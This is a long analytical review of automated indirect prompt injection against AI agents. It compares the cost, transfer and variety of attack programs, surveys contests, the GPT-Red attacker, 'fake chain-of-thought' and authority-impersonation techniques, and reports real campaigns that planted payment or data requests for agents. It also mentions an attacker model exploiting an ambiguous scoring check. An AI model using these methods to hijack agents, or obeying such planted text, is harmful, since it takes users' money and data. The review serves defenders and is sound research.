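The number of attempts matters most when the target's owner might notice repeated attacks or cut off access. An attacker who practises on a private copy will care more about elapsed time and the amount of computing needed. The next table compares these for the runs against Qwen3.6-35B on AgentDojo. A GPU-hour is one hour on one graphics processor.

| Attack program | Agent runs | Elapsed hours | GPU-hours | One-time preparation |
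|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained attacker from *Climbing the Hill* | 94,900 | at least 15 | at least 63 | about 78 GPU-hours |
| PIMiner | 39,700 | at least 51 | over 220 | about 2 GPU-hours |
| AutoPI, rewriting | 229,100 | 33 | 145 | none |
| AutoPI, catalogue | 305,400 | 23 | 96 | none |

A different method did best in each column. PIMiner made the fewest agent runs but took the longest, because its attacker model writes about ten thousand tokens before each attempt. The trained attacker took the least time. It also used the fewest GPU-hours excluding training, but with training it needed at least 141, more than AutoPI's catalogue did. The totals aren't directly comparable, because the trained attacker made all 100 attempts in every scenario while AutoPI stopped when it succeeded, and the number of processors varied from five to seven.

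How long an attack takes depends on how many attempts the program can run at once. In the tests on Claude Haiku 5.5, AutoPI made about 100 attempts a minute on two processors, and PIMiner made about two. AutoPI attacks many scenarios in parallel, while PIMiner's attempts on a scenario have to run one after another. The total rate matters most to a criminal with thousands of targets. An attacker with a single target gains less from AutoPI's parallel design, because a rewrite that uses feedback from the last failure can't start until that attempt has finished.

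Attacks on open models are cheap. At an illustrative rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, AutoPI's whole catalogue run would cost about $190. It broke roughly 400 scenarios, so each success would cost less than 50 cents, including the cost of running the target. Attacking a commercial model also incurs its owner's fees, which Damianakis and Psounis leave out of their figures for Claude Haiku 5.5. If each agent run cost one cent, the 44,500 runs would cost $445, for two scenarios beyond those the static text had already broken. The target's resistance raises the cost of a success from less than 50 cents to a few hundred dollars, without changing the cost of an attempt.

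Training is a one-time cost, so its weight depends on how often the attacker uses the result. If T is the cost of training, c the cost of running one attempt and N the number of attempts, the average cost per attempt is

c + T/N.

For the trained attacker, c is about 1.8 GPU-seconds and T is about 78 GPU-hours, or 281,000 GPU-seconds. Training adds 2.8 GPU-seconds to each of the roughly 99,000 attempts in these experiments. It would add 281 GPU-seconds per attempt over a thousand attempts, but less than 0.3 over a million. Someone who wants to break into a single system would do better with a program that needs no training, unless they can make only a few attempts on that system. In that case, a 42.6% chance of succeeding with the first text justifies a good deal of preparation.

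The figure of 78 GPU-hours is an estimate. The researchers repeated one stage of the training against Qwen3.6-35B, which took 28,800 agent runs and 13 hours on two GPUs, and multiplied the GPU-hours by three because the original attacker went through three stages. The original attacker trained against paid models, up to GPT-5.6 Terra, so its real cost was probably higher.

That single stage also suggests how long a trained attacker might need to catch up after a model update. If one more stage is enough, and the new model answers as quickly as a local copy of Qwen3.6-35B, retraining takes about half a day. AutoPI can make its first attempt on a new model within seconds, but on a model like Claude Haiku 5.5 it may fail hundreds more times. Money can run out before either of them succeeds. *Climbing the Hill* stopped at GPT-5.6 Terra because a training stage against the next, more robust model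 would have cost too much.

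## Whether real attackers can get enough attempts and feedback

The attack programs in these experiments could keep trying until their budget ran out, and most got feedback from each attempt. An outsider attacking a deployed system may get to send only one email and never find out what happened to it. The laboratory counts apply to real attacks only if the outsider can practise as freely, either on the target or on something similar.

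### What experiments give the attacker

In experiments, the attacker usually knows what the user will ask, learns the result of each attempt, and faces no penalty for failure. In many, the attacker also sees how the agent responded. Hofer and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography and assume the attacker knows how the system works. Their attacker knows the agent's tools and prompt templates, and in the single-task tests also knows details such as file names and email addresses. The trained attacker in *Climbing the Hill* reads the user's request and the surrounding document before it writes an injection.

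AutoDojo, the program by Ma and colleagues, gets no information about the request or the defence. But the test environment runs every candidate attack against the same set of requests and immediately returns the number of successes, which no live website would do.

Attackers had the most favorable conditions in the public competition behind the IPI Arena benchmark, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. They saw the whole conversation before writing their text, knew exactly which action the agent had to take, and could see its response immediately. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers would have to discover details such as tool names and email IDs themselves, and therefore treat their success rates as an upper bound for attacks with a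 single injected text. That is reasonable given the access participants had, but a more skilled attacker with the same access could still do better.

A penalty for failure would change the results considerably. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that each failure has a probability d of alerting someone who then shuts the attacker out. An attacker who continues until one or the other happens succeeds with probability

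p / (p + (1 − p)d).

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and failures alert no one, 100 attempts give a better than 99% chance of at least one success. If one failure in ten alerts someone, the chance of succeeding before anyone is alerted is 34%, even with unlimited attempts. If half of failures do, it is under 10%. A program that learns from its failures would do somewhat better.

The user may also notice an attack that works. For an attack to succeed in the competition, the agent's final reply had to meet certain criteria, which always included hiding the attack. When an injection got the agent to take the harmful action, the reply met the criteria about 53% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 24% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5. AgentDojo has no such requirement, so it counts a theft as a success even if the agent tells the user about the payment.

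### What outsiders can learn about their targets

How much of this an outsider has depends on the target.

| Target | User's request | Sign of success | Agent's transcript | Cost of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public product, on the attacker's own account | The attacker writes it | Immediate | Replies and often tool calls | Fees, possibly a closed account |
| Private company agent | A guess | Only if something reaches the attacker | Usually none | The text stays with the victim as evidence |
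| Unknown agents reading a web page | Unknown and varied | Only if something reaches the attacker | None | Little, until someone reports the page |

An attacker who subscribes to a public product has nearly everything that an experiment provides. In August 2025, the researcher Johann Rehberger published a daily report on prompt injection flaws in AI products. By the middle of the month, he had covered ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot, Claude Code, Devin and several others, according to *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025). Attackers who sign up for these products can test them too.

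Private agents are much harder to observe. An assistant that summarises one employee's inbox shows an outsider nothing, but some private agents reveal a little. A support agent that answers customers by email shows the attacker its reply but not its tool calls, and an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub may post its comments in public.

### Practising on a copy

Attackers can develop an injection on their own account and use it on other people only once it works, so victims don't see the failed attempts. Guy's workflow ran on such an account. The account has the same model and built-in defences as the victim's, but not the victim's files or settings.

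An injection that worked once may fail when the same text is used again. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition, including on the models they had originally broken. On the Claude and GPT models, attacks that had worked once worked again at least half the time, but far from always, so some of the original successes were evidently lucky. An attacker who stops at the first success may therefore plant text that fails on many of the victims.

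Attackers can easily avoid this by repeating the test on a copy. If an injection works ten times out of ten, the attacker can be 95% confident that its success rate is at least 74% in that exact situation. The result is weaker evidence of how well the injection will work on a victim who phrases the request differently or has other documents open.

### Developing an injection on another model

Attackers can practise on an open model without attracting the attention of the target's provider, but the injection then has to work on the target model too. Hofer and colleagues tested this with GCG strings they had optimized on Qwen3-4B. They chose 20 pairs of user and injection tasks on which the strings had worked, then tried the strings unchanged on seven other models. The table shows the share of test runs that succeeded.

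| Model | Strings made for one task | Universal strings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the original target | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% each | under 2% each |

The strings lost much of their effect on larger Qwen models and nearly all of it on most other companies' models. An attacker who knows that a company uses a large Qwen model could practise on a small one on their own computer, but this would help little against GPT-5. The universal strings did worse than the tailored ones on the original model but better on the larger Qwen models, perhaps because they depended less on the details of one case.

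Injections written in ordinary language can transfer much better, but mainly from resistant models to weaker ones. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the competition's successful attacks, the 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had broken the open model Qwen3 VL 235B worked 25% to 64% of the time on other vulnerable models, but only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5.

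Readable wording therefore doesn't make up for practising on an easy target. The most resistant models in the competition were commercial, so an attacker practising on them would have to send attempts to companies that can inspect those attempts. The result for Opus 4.5 comes from only 44 attacks, and participants may have reused ideas they had seen work on other models, which would make attacks appear to transfer better than they do. The test also kept the scenario the same, so it measured transfer between models but not between tasks.

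A trained attacker model can transfer too, although here attackers reuse the model rather than a particular text. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin and colleagues trained an attacker model against GPT-5-nano, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, and then tried it on six models it had never attacked. It wrote ten injections for each case without feedback on whether any had worked.

| Target | Single attempts that succeeded | Cases broken within ten attempts | GitHub cases only | Shopping cases only |
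|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 71.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B-SecOPD | 49.0% | 87.1% | 80.0% | 82.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21.4% | 47.3% | 80.0% | 15.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 14.2% | 35.5% | 46.7% | 25.0% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 7.7% | 22.3% | 43.9% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.6% | 21.8% | 25.6% | 20.0% |

The last two columns also show success within ten attempts. The Qwen model in the table had extra training to resist adaptive injections. Before the attacker model was trained, it succeeded in none of the cases on five of the six targets and in 0.2% of cases on Muse Spark 1.2, so nearly all of its success came from practice on OpenAI's models.

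This is the strongest evidence that an attacker can manage without feedback from the target. A 21% chance of success on the first attempt at GPT-6 Luna matters a lot to an attacker who may be shut out after a few failures. But the automated attacker still had access to each user's request, and it did best on GitHub cases, which it had been trained on. The six targets did not include any Claude model or the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra.

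The attacker also had some success in unfamiliar applications. Without training on the AgentDojo benchmark, it broke 29.9% of the cases on GPT-5.6 Terra within ten attempts. Difficulty again varied widely by setting, and the attacker broke 91.4% of the Slack cases but only 17.7% of the office ones.

Yin and colleagues then tested whether an attacker trained against one version of a model still works on the next. They trained the attacker further against Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, which raised its success rate within ten attempts from 35.5% to 82.3%. Meta reports that the next version, Muse Spark 1.3, resists injections better, and without the extra training the attacker's success rate fell from 35.5% on version 1.2 to 22.0% on version 1.3. But the attacker trained on version 1.2 still succeeded in 73.9% of cases on version 1.3 with no new training, a drop of about eight percentage points.

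### Writing one text for many readers

Attackers who don't know the user's request can try to write a single injection that works across many requests. Against GPT-5, Hofer and colleagues' universal TAP attack did at least as well on new combinations of tasks as on those used to develop it, but it never worked in the travel setting, which had not been used in development. The attacker therefore needed a fair idea of what the agent was for, but not the user's exact request.

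People in the competition also found wording they could reuse. Dziemian and colleagues identified a group of 63 nearly identical texts that succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. They found the group by comparing successful attacks, so its size doesn't show how often the same wording failed.

A prompt injection that works for many requests still needs testing. Counting successes, as Ma and colleagues suggest, works when the goal is to steal payments. An attacker who wants to delete the victim's files or slant a summary can count successes only if there is some other way to see the effect.

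The attacker also may not know how many agents read the page, so three payments could come from 30 readers or from 3,000. Suppose one text succeeds with 1% of agents and another with 2%. If 100 agents read each, the better text gets more successes only about 61% of the time, and the worse one has a 37% chance of getting none. With 1,000 readers each, the better text gets more successes about 96% of the time.

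Waiting for those readers would make the search slow, because each of AutoDojo's six rounds depends on the results of the last. If each round needed 1,000 readers and 1,000 suitable agents visited the page every week, the search would take six weeks. An attacker with many popular pages could go faster, but would also show unfinished attacks to more people who might report them.

### Injections found outside laboratories

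In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that collects 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. Its researchers looked for familiar phrases, used Gemini to judge the intent of the text, and checked the results by hand. They found mostly pranks, instructions for AI summaries, attempts to keep AI agents away, and businesses trying to get AI assistants to recommend them. A few injections aimed to steal data or delete files, but these were crude, and the researchers saw little use of the more advanced methods published in 2025.

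Google reported that detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it gave no absolute numbers, so the increase could reflect a small number of extra pages. The search would also miss injections that avoid familiar phrases, as the false billing notice generated by AutoDojo does, and the archive leaves out most social media. The results are therefore good evidence that crude injections are common, but weak evidence that sophisticated ones are rare. At least one of the promotional injections appeared to come from an automated marketing tool, so some injection writing already seems to be automated.

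By July 2026, attackers were asking agents for money. That month, the security company Zscaler described two campaigns in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. In one, the attackers made a fake documentation page for a Python library, filled it with search terms so that coding agents would find it, and hid instructions in it to buy a $3 licence or send about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency. They also had ten GitHub repositories that linked to similar sites on subjects ranging from restaurant bookings to visas.

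Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments, gave it no spending limit, and ran it with 26 models in a sandbox. Four of the models made the payment: two Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The other campaign used a fake version of the cryptocurrency site DeBank, with instructions for AI systems to treat it as the real one. No model accepted the fake site as real when Zscaler also supplied the official site. When it didn't, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each accepted the fake in one version of the test.

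These are a vendor's own tests, and they don't show that the campaigns made any money from agents. The attackers' wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the page requested, and Zscaler suspects they came from earlier scams. The page also asked human developers to pay, so even if a payment for the right amount had arrived, the attackers might not have known whether a person or an agent sent it. That would make it poor feedback for improving the injection.

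Criminals can also buy tools that produce injections. In July 2026, the security company Proofpoint reported in *Notes from Underground* that sellers on closed forums offered generators for emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages, with subscriptions starting at about $150 a month. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) covered the tools in August, but it relies on Proofpoint's report and isn't independent evidence.

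Proofpoint calls the tools experimental and doubts whether an agent would process the hidden text in one of the PDF examples. The tools automate hiding a command in a file, which helps attackers plant text in many places. Nothing in Proofpoint's account suggests that the tools test the command on an agent and rewrite it after a failure, as TAP and AutoDojo do. The commands in the examples are mostly plain orders to send or upload data. Proofpoint suspects that criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well.

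Vendors' counts of attacks can rest on indirect evidence. Check Point's *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape* reports that indirect prompt injections rose fivefold in three months. The company's own summary of the findings, Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), instead describes a rise in detections of "longer malicious payloads", which grew roughly fivefold between March and May, to nearly 1% of the prompts that the company observed. Check Point takes this as a sign of indirect injection because text planted in documents tends to be longer. But a long jailbreak that a user pasted into a chatbot could presumably count too, and a change in customers or detection methods could also affect the rate.

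Reports from the autumn describe new users of the technique and new places where it appears, but no confirmed successes. In October 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Barracuda had found emails designed to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. Even if the assistant ignores the injection, the attacker can still profit from deceiving the recipient.

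In December, it emerged that Alibaba Cloud's servers had been answering some requests from its command-line tool with instructions for AI agents, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). The text was a request for the user's login name, the agent's own operating instructions and other details. The developer who reported it found that the text appeared only when a request carried the tool's exact identifying string. Alibaba said the text was a measure against suspected automated abuse and that it would stop returning such prompts. There is no sign that any agent sent the data.

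In this case, the company whose service the agent was using planted the text. Such a company is unusually well placed to attack because it can automatically pick out requests that probably come from agents, answer each agent with a different text, and see what they send next. A criminal who took over a popular online service could get much the same number of attempts and amount of feedback. The reports on Alibaba's case describe selecting agents and planting text, but they don't describe any attempt to improve the text.

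### Whether injections change in response to defences

Some attackers have responded to defences that use AI by targeting the defender's language model. In May 2026, Check Point Research described phishing emails that contained invisible text meant to get them past AI-powered filters. Proofpoint mentions a scam page, found earlier that year by the security team Unit 42, that contained hidden instructions to approve it, aimed at AI systems that review advertisements.

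The attackers in the payment scam Zscaler reported may have anticipated a defence and changed the payload instead of the escape. Amit Banker, who directs security research at Zscaler, told SC Media that they may have kept the amounts between $1 and $5 to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. But they could equally have chosen small amounts to look normal to the human developers who saw the same page.

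In these cases, attackers accounted for a general type of defence, but none revised an injection after a particular defence blocked it, so the cases don't show how long that takes. The closest example is hackerbot-claw's second, subtler attempt on the AI code reviewer that had rejected its first.

Failed versions became public in that case because the bot was working on a live project. An attacker who practised on a private copy would leave no such record. Investigators would see only the final text and couldn't tell whether it had taken one attempt or 500.

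## Whether automated attackers still depend on human invention

Even with unlimited private practice, an attack program may run out of new kinds of attack to try. Most of the attack programs of 2025 and 2026 vary tricks that people invented, and in 2025 people were still finding injections that programs missed. Two studies have since compared people and programs directly. People did better in one and the program did better in the other, partly because the researchers counted human success differently.

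### People against the 2025 search

Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They also ran their evolutionary search on 29 of the contest's scenarios, with up to 800 queries for each. The participants collectively broke all 29, while the search broke 20 (69%).

This compares a crowd with a single run of the search per scenario. If 100 people each have a 5% chance of breaking a scenario, there is a 99% chance that at least one will succeed. Most submissions did fail, and on GPT-5 Mini protected by Prompt Sandwiching, only 0.2% to 0.3% worked. If luck alone had decided which scenarios the search broke, three runs per scenario would have broken 97% of them (1 − 0.31³). Some scenarios are surely harder than others, so the real gain would be smaller.

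Counting attempts doesn't make the comparison fair either. The best entrant needed as few as 50 queries, but people write queries slowly, so a program can use many more and still finish sooner. The contest's rules also made the task harder for people. Entrants didn't know which model they faced or whether a defence was running, whereas the search received confidence scores from several of the filters. An entrant's text earned points only if it also let the agent finish the user's task, and shorter texts earned more, while the search only had to achieve the attacker's goal.

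A comparison with individuals avoids the crowd effect, but only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75% of the scenarios, about two more than the search, and the search beat the other two people. People also spent more effort on some scenarios than on others. With so few people, this suggests at most that the search was already about as good as a committed individual in October 2025.

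The search was less impressive as a source of new ideas. It tried encoded text, other languages, unusual formats such as poems and computer code, and disguises such as fake system logs. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among them, though they say this was an impression "at a glance", not a systematic check.

The attacker model did work out one trick against a defence called MELON, which checks the agent by having it summarise the fetched text in a second run. After people gave the model MELON's published description and code, it quickly found a flaw in the defence and wrote injections that applied only when the agent was not summarising.

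### What a larger crowd achieved

The contest behind the IPI Arena benchmark shows that a crowd of attackers can fail to break some scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues offered $40,000 in prizes over three weeks in late 2025. About 3% of attempts succeeded overall, ranging from 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. Participants broke all 37 main scenarios on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 13 on Opus 4.5, despite about 12,000 attempts on that model.

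The number of successes on each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so people evidently kept finding injections that worked but didn't get much better at finding them. The exceptions were a few sudden rises on the weaker models, some of which coincided with the discovery of a widely reusable template.

Those discoveries came from few people. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios. In four of the groups, including the largest (63 texts), a single person had written every text. Finding such a template may take unusual skill, but adapting it to another scenario takes little, and a language model could do the adapting.

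All of these models date from 2025, so the contest is weak evidence of how people would do against the leading models of late 2026. Wallace and colleagues reran the contest's saved attacks on GPT-5.6 and found that none worked, though the automatic grader wrongly counted one as a success. But people wrote those attacks months earlier for other models, so the result doesn't show what the same people could write after a few days of practice on GPT-5.6.

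### GPT-Red against people

OpenAI used the IPI Arena scenarios to compare GPT-Red, its trained attacker, with human attackers. The researchers replaced the human-written injections with new ones written by GPT-Red and tested them on GPT-5.1. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios or goals. Wallace and colleagues report that it succeeded on 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

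The 13% can't be the share of scenarios that contestants collectively broke. The benchmark built from the contest contains 109 successful attacks on GPT-5.1, with at most nine per scenario, so people must have broken at least 13 of the 41 scenarios, or about a third. The contest also included GPT-5.1 only in its last wave, so people had less time to attack it.

OpenAI's paper describes the human result as an average success rate. This average may cover all of the contest's saved attacks, rerun on GPT-5.1, although people had developed most of them on other models. In any case, it measures how well a typical human attack works, not the best a crowd could do.

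GPT-Red could also practise on GPT-5.1 before submitting a final injection. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.5, an ordinary model without GPT-Red's training, did about as well as the human average when it wrote a single injection without practice, and much better when it could test its drafts on the target. GPT-Red did better still. The human contestants could test their drafts too, so practice alone doesn't explain why GPT-Red beat them.

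In another test, the researchers gave GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 the same ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent and let both models carry lessons from one task to the next. The models made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red solved harder ones. GPT-Red's training evidently helped it attack difficult targets in ways that access to the target alone did not.

By mid-2026, a well-funded laboratory had a program, GPT-Red, that wrote better injections than a typical contestant. That overturns the 2025 finding for average attackers, but a large crowd, or the few people who find reusable templates, might still break scenarios that GPT-Red can't. Nobody has settled this for the newest models, because both comparisons used targets from 2025.

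### Whether GPT-Red invented anything

The best candidate for an attack idea invented by a machine is the "fake chain-of-thought" attack, in which planted text imitates the model's reasoning so that the model treats it as its own and continues from it. Wallace and colleagues call this "a novel class" of direct prompt injection in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red, and they credit an early version of GPT-Red with finding it. The attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

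In a footnote, the accompanying paper makes the narrower claim that the attack was "independently novel" when GPT-Red found it, and acknowledges that Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell also discovered it in their work on role confusion. Contestants had also used it in late 2025. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the contest's attempts into 27 strategies and found fake reasoning in almost 14,000 attempts. It had the highest success rate, at 4.3%, but the next strategy reached 4.1%, and a typical attempt combined about four strategies.

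People and GPT-Red therefore arrived at the same idea at around the same time. That is good evidence that training can produce a powerful attack without anyone writing it into the program, but it doesn't show that GPT-Red went beyond what people would have found. It is also hard to establish that GPT-Red found the idea independently, because it started from GPT-5.5, whose training text may have included similar tricks.

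Other successes relied on older ideas. GPT-Red got OpenAI's vending-machine agent to cut a price to $0.50 with false metadata that made its message appear to come from a trusted administrator. Impersonating an authority figure is among the most familiar forms of prompt injection. In a different exercise, GPT-Red learned to find a secret PIN by repeatedly narrowing down the possibilities, a standard search method applied to a new problem.

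An attack program trained to succeed may also stop producing new kinds of attack. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, an attacker trained against a single defending model often settled on a narrow class of strategies. Wallace and colleagues then added many defenders, chosen to resist different kinds of attack, so that no one trick would work on all of them. To test this, they trained an early version of the attacker against nine fixed models. Attacks it found for one model didn't always work on the other eight, which suggests that it had learned to exploit each model's particular weaknesses.

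The collapse onto a few strategies therefore happened in early runs and isn't a finding about the finished GPT-Red. From reading examples, the researchers judge the final model's attacks to be diverse. They don't report how many distinct techniques it uses, so its variety is hard to compare with that of other programs.

### Why variety matters

An attacker who relies on one trick has to start again when a new model resists it. Testers who try only one trick may also call a model safe when a different trick would have broken it at once, as happened with the Gemini model that resisted a general search better than a search restricted to fake conversation turns.

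*AutoPI* measures variety with its catalogue, which groups 132 ways of building an injection into 34 broader techniques, such as claiming authority or switching languages. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled each successful text three times without being told which program had written it, and a technique counted if at least two labels agreed. The table shows how many techniques appeared in each program's successful texts against Qwen3.6-35B on AgentDojo.

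| Attack program | Techniques, of 34 | Narrower methods, of 132 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, catalogue | 31 | 78 |
| PIMiner | 22 | 48 |
| Trained attacker from *Climbing the Hill* | 21 | 38 |
| AutoDojo | 21 | 38 |
| AutoPI, rewriting | 20 | 35 |

The last four programs search for whatever succeeds most often, and they end up with similar totals. They also rely heavily on a few tactics. Over 99% of the trained attacker's successful attacks included some claim of authority, and 95% included an argument that the agent had an obligation to act. Yet the trained attacker broke about twice as many scenarios as the systematic sweep through the catalogue. It would therefore be more useful to a thief attacking this model, though a tester would learn more from the sweep about the different ways the model can fail.

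The sweep's lead is smaller than the table suggests. The programs broke different numbers of scenarios, and a larger collection of successes has more chances to include a rare technique. When the researchers compared 98 successes from each program, the sweep's contained 22.9 techniques on average, PIMiner's 20.4 and the trained attacker's 16.5. On a separate measure, which compares the texts' meanings without using the catalogue, PIMiner matched or beat the sweep over the full set of scenarios. The sweep led on that measure only after the researchers removed the scenarios that AgentDojo's static attack already breaks.

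Another attack program, ASPIRE, shows the same trade-off. According to *AutoPI*, ASPIRE succeeded slightly more often when it concentrated on methods that had already worked (45.5%) than when it only explored (40.0%), but it found fewer distinct vulnerabilities (24 compared with 81).

The sweep's variety comes from people. Damianakis and Psounis drew the catalogue from their survey of existing attack techniques and chose the order in which the program tries them, putting those they thought most promising near the front. Of the 132 entries, 54 never succeeded on Qwen3.6-35B. The measure also can't detect invention, because it gives credit only for techniques already in the catalogue, so a program that devised a 35th would score nothing for it.

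### When machine-made attacks are too alike

Training a model to resist injection using repetitive attacks can also leave it slightly more vulnerable to other attacks. *AutoPI* describes an experiment from *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), in which researchers added attacks from a trained attacker to a model's safety training. The added attacks clustered around two templates. A family of attacks not included in the training succeeded 30.7% of the time, compared with 25.7% without the additions.

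Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports a similar effect in work by university researchers in Canada, China and Sweden. They ran two trained attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks with 7,132 working attacks, and RL-Hammer broke 33.39% with 4,282.

The researchers then trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen. The most successful attack hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks (47.5%), and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's smaller collection in 11 of 40 (27.5%).

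Eight tasks out of 40 is a small difference, and the researchers had deliberately picked tasks in which simple attacks broke the unprotected model, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups. The two experiments use similar methods and may come from the same project, so they support each other less than two unrelated studies would.

This is probably because both attackers kept rewording a few successful tricks. Their checks were meant to force variety but measured differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers found that it could satisfy its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. According to Zorz, the researchers' own system, PIPETTE, instead sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attacker an extra reward for using one it hasn't used before. If this works as intended, people have to decide to reward new techniques but don't have to think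 of them.

### What people still supply

People chose the goals in all of these experiments. Dziemian and colleagues designed the contest's scenarios with AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI's researchers gave GPT-Red three objectives for the vending machine. Choosing a goal requires little invention, however, so needing people to do it is only a weak limit on automation.

Scoring rules take more care, because a program will exploit a bad one. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model had to avoid outputting Unicode symbols or pictograms. An attacker model asked for an answer in Chinese, and the checking code counted the answer as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attacker models commonly exploit such ambiguous cases. They use code and language models to reject invalid attacks, and they read samples to see whether the checks work.

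Nasr and colleagues had to write different scoring formulas for different defences. Even in their contest for human attackers, the automatic check sometimes failed, and human judges had to rule on appeals. Criminals may need less of this work, because they can see whether a stolen payment has arrived and don't care whether the attack was a fair test of the model.

People also supply hints about what to try. In Nasr and colleagues' search, another language model drafted the attacker model's instructions, and a person edited them, adding tips and rules. Their trained attacker received the section of each defence's paper that explains how the defence works. AutoDojo starts from published attacks, and AutoPI starts from its catalogue.

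This kind of dependence does little to slow attackers down, because the hints are public and any program can use a trick once someone has thought of it. AutoPI reads its catalogue of techniques from a file, so adding one takes only a new entry, with no code changes or training. Even if programs never invented a technique, they could start testing a new human one against many targets the day it was published.

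Coming up with new ideas is the human contribution that is hardest to replace and to measure. A convincing test would need an attack that works on a current model, fits no known technique, and didn't appear in the attacker model's training text. Fake chain-of-thought comes closest among the published examples, but that one also came from people.

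## What the evidence implies for defenders

Defenders can't stop people from inventing new injections, but they can decide how to test an agent, how many attempts to allow, how fast to repair a weakness, and what a hijacked agent can do. The experiments support some of the usual advice on these points much better than the rest.

### Testing with attackers that adapt

To learn whether a defence works, a developer has to attack it with texts written to beat it. Ma and colleagues tested ten defences twice, first with AgentDojo's static attack and then with AutoDojo. The table shows some of their results for GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, on 389 attack cases from the banking, Slack and travel settings. "Tasks completed" is the share of 57 ordinary user tasks that the agent finished when nobody was attacking it.

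| Defence | What it does | Tasks completed | Static attack | AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| DataFilter | A language model removes injected instructions | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | A classifier deletes suspicious sentences | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| PIGuard | A classifier deletes suspicious sentences | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DRIFT | A language model plans the steps and checks departures from them | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
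| Progent | Rules limit which tools the agent may call | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| ROPE | Software blocks sensitive values that came from untrusted text | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | A model writes the plan before anything reads untrusted text | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A developer who used only the static attack would rate PIGuard as highly as CaMeL and well above Progent. Against AutoDojo, PIGuard failed more than three times as often as Progent, while CaMeL still blocked everything. The static test misranked the defences and overstated how much some of them protect. But the static attack did better than AutoDojo in a few rows, so a tester should run both and count a case as broken if either works.

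A low attack success rate may also have nothing to do with the defence. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the static attack succeeded in only 0.3% of cases with no defence at all, so almost any product would have looked effective. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of 949 attack cases adapted from AgentDojo succeeded against GPT-5.5 without a defence. The paper warns against reading this as general robustness, since stronger adaptive attacks might still work.

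The main objection to adaptive testing is that its results depend on the attacker. A weak attack program can make a weak defence look strong, and a longer search may find more successful attacks. AutoDojo's success rate against PIGuard was 26.0% after two rounds, 28.0% after six and 30.8% after 12, with most of the late gains in the travel setting. Its rates against Progent and DRIFT are probably too low because, to save money, Ma and colleagues ran the search against versions of those defences that used a cheaper language model than the one in the final test. Nasr and colleagues argue that a test can prove that a defence is broken but not that it is robust.

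That is a reason to publish the conditions of the test along with the score. A useful report names the attack program, says what it knew about the defence, and gives success within one, ten and 100 attempts instead of a single rate. If the attacker writes its texts without learning from failures, testers can estimate the whole curve from one batch. For a scenario in which c of n attempts worked, the estimated chance of at least one success within k attempts is

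1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. If three of 100 attempts worked, the estimate for ten attempts is 27.3%. The tester works this out for each scenario and then averages, which avoids treating easy and hard scenarios as if they were the same. For a program that does learn from failures, the tester has to run complete searches and record when each one first succeeds.

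### Making attempts scarce

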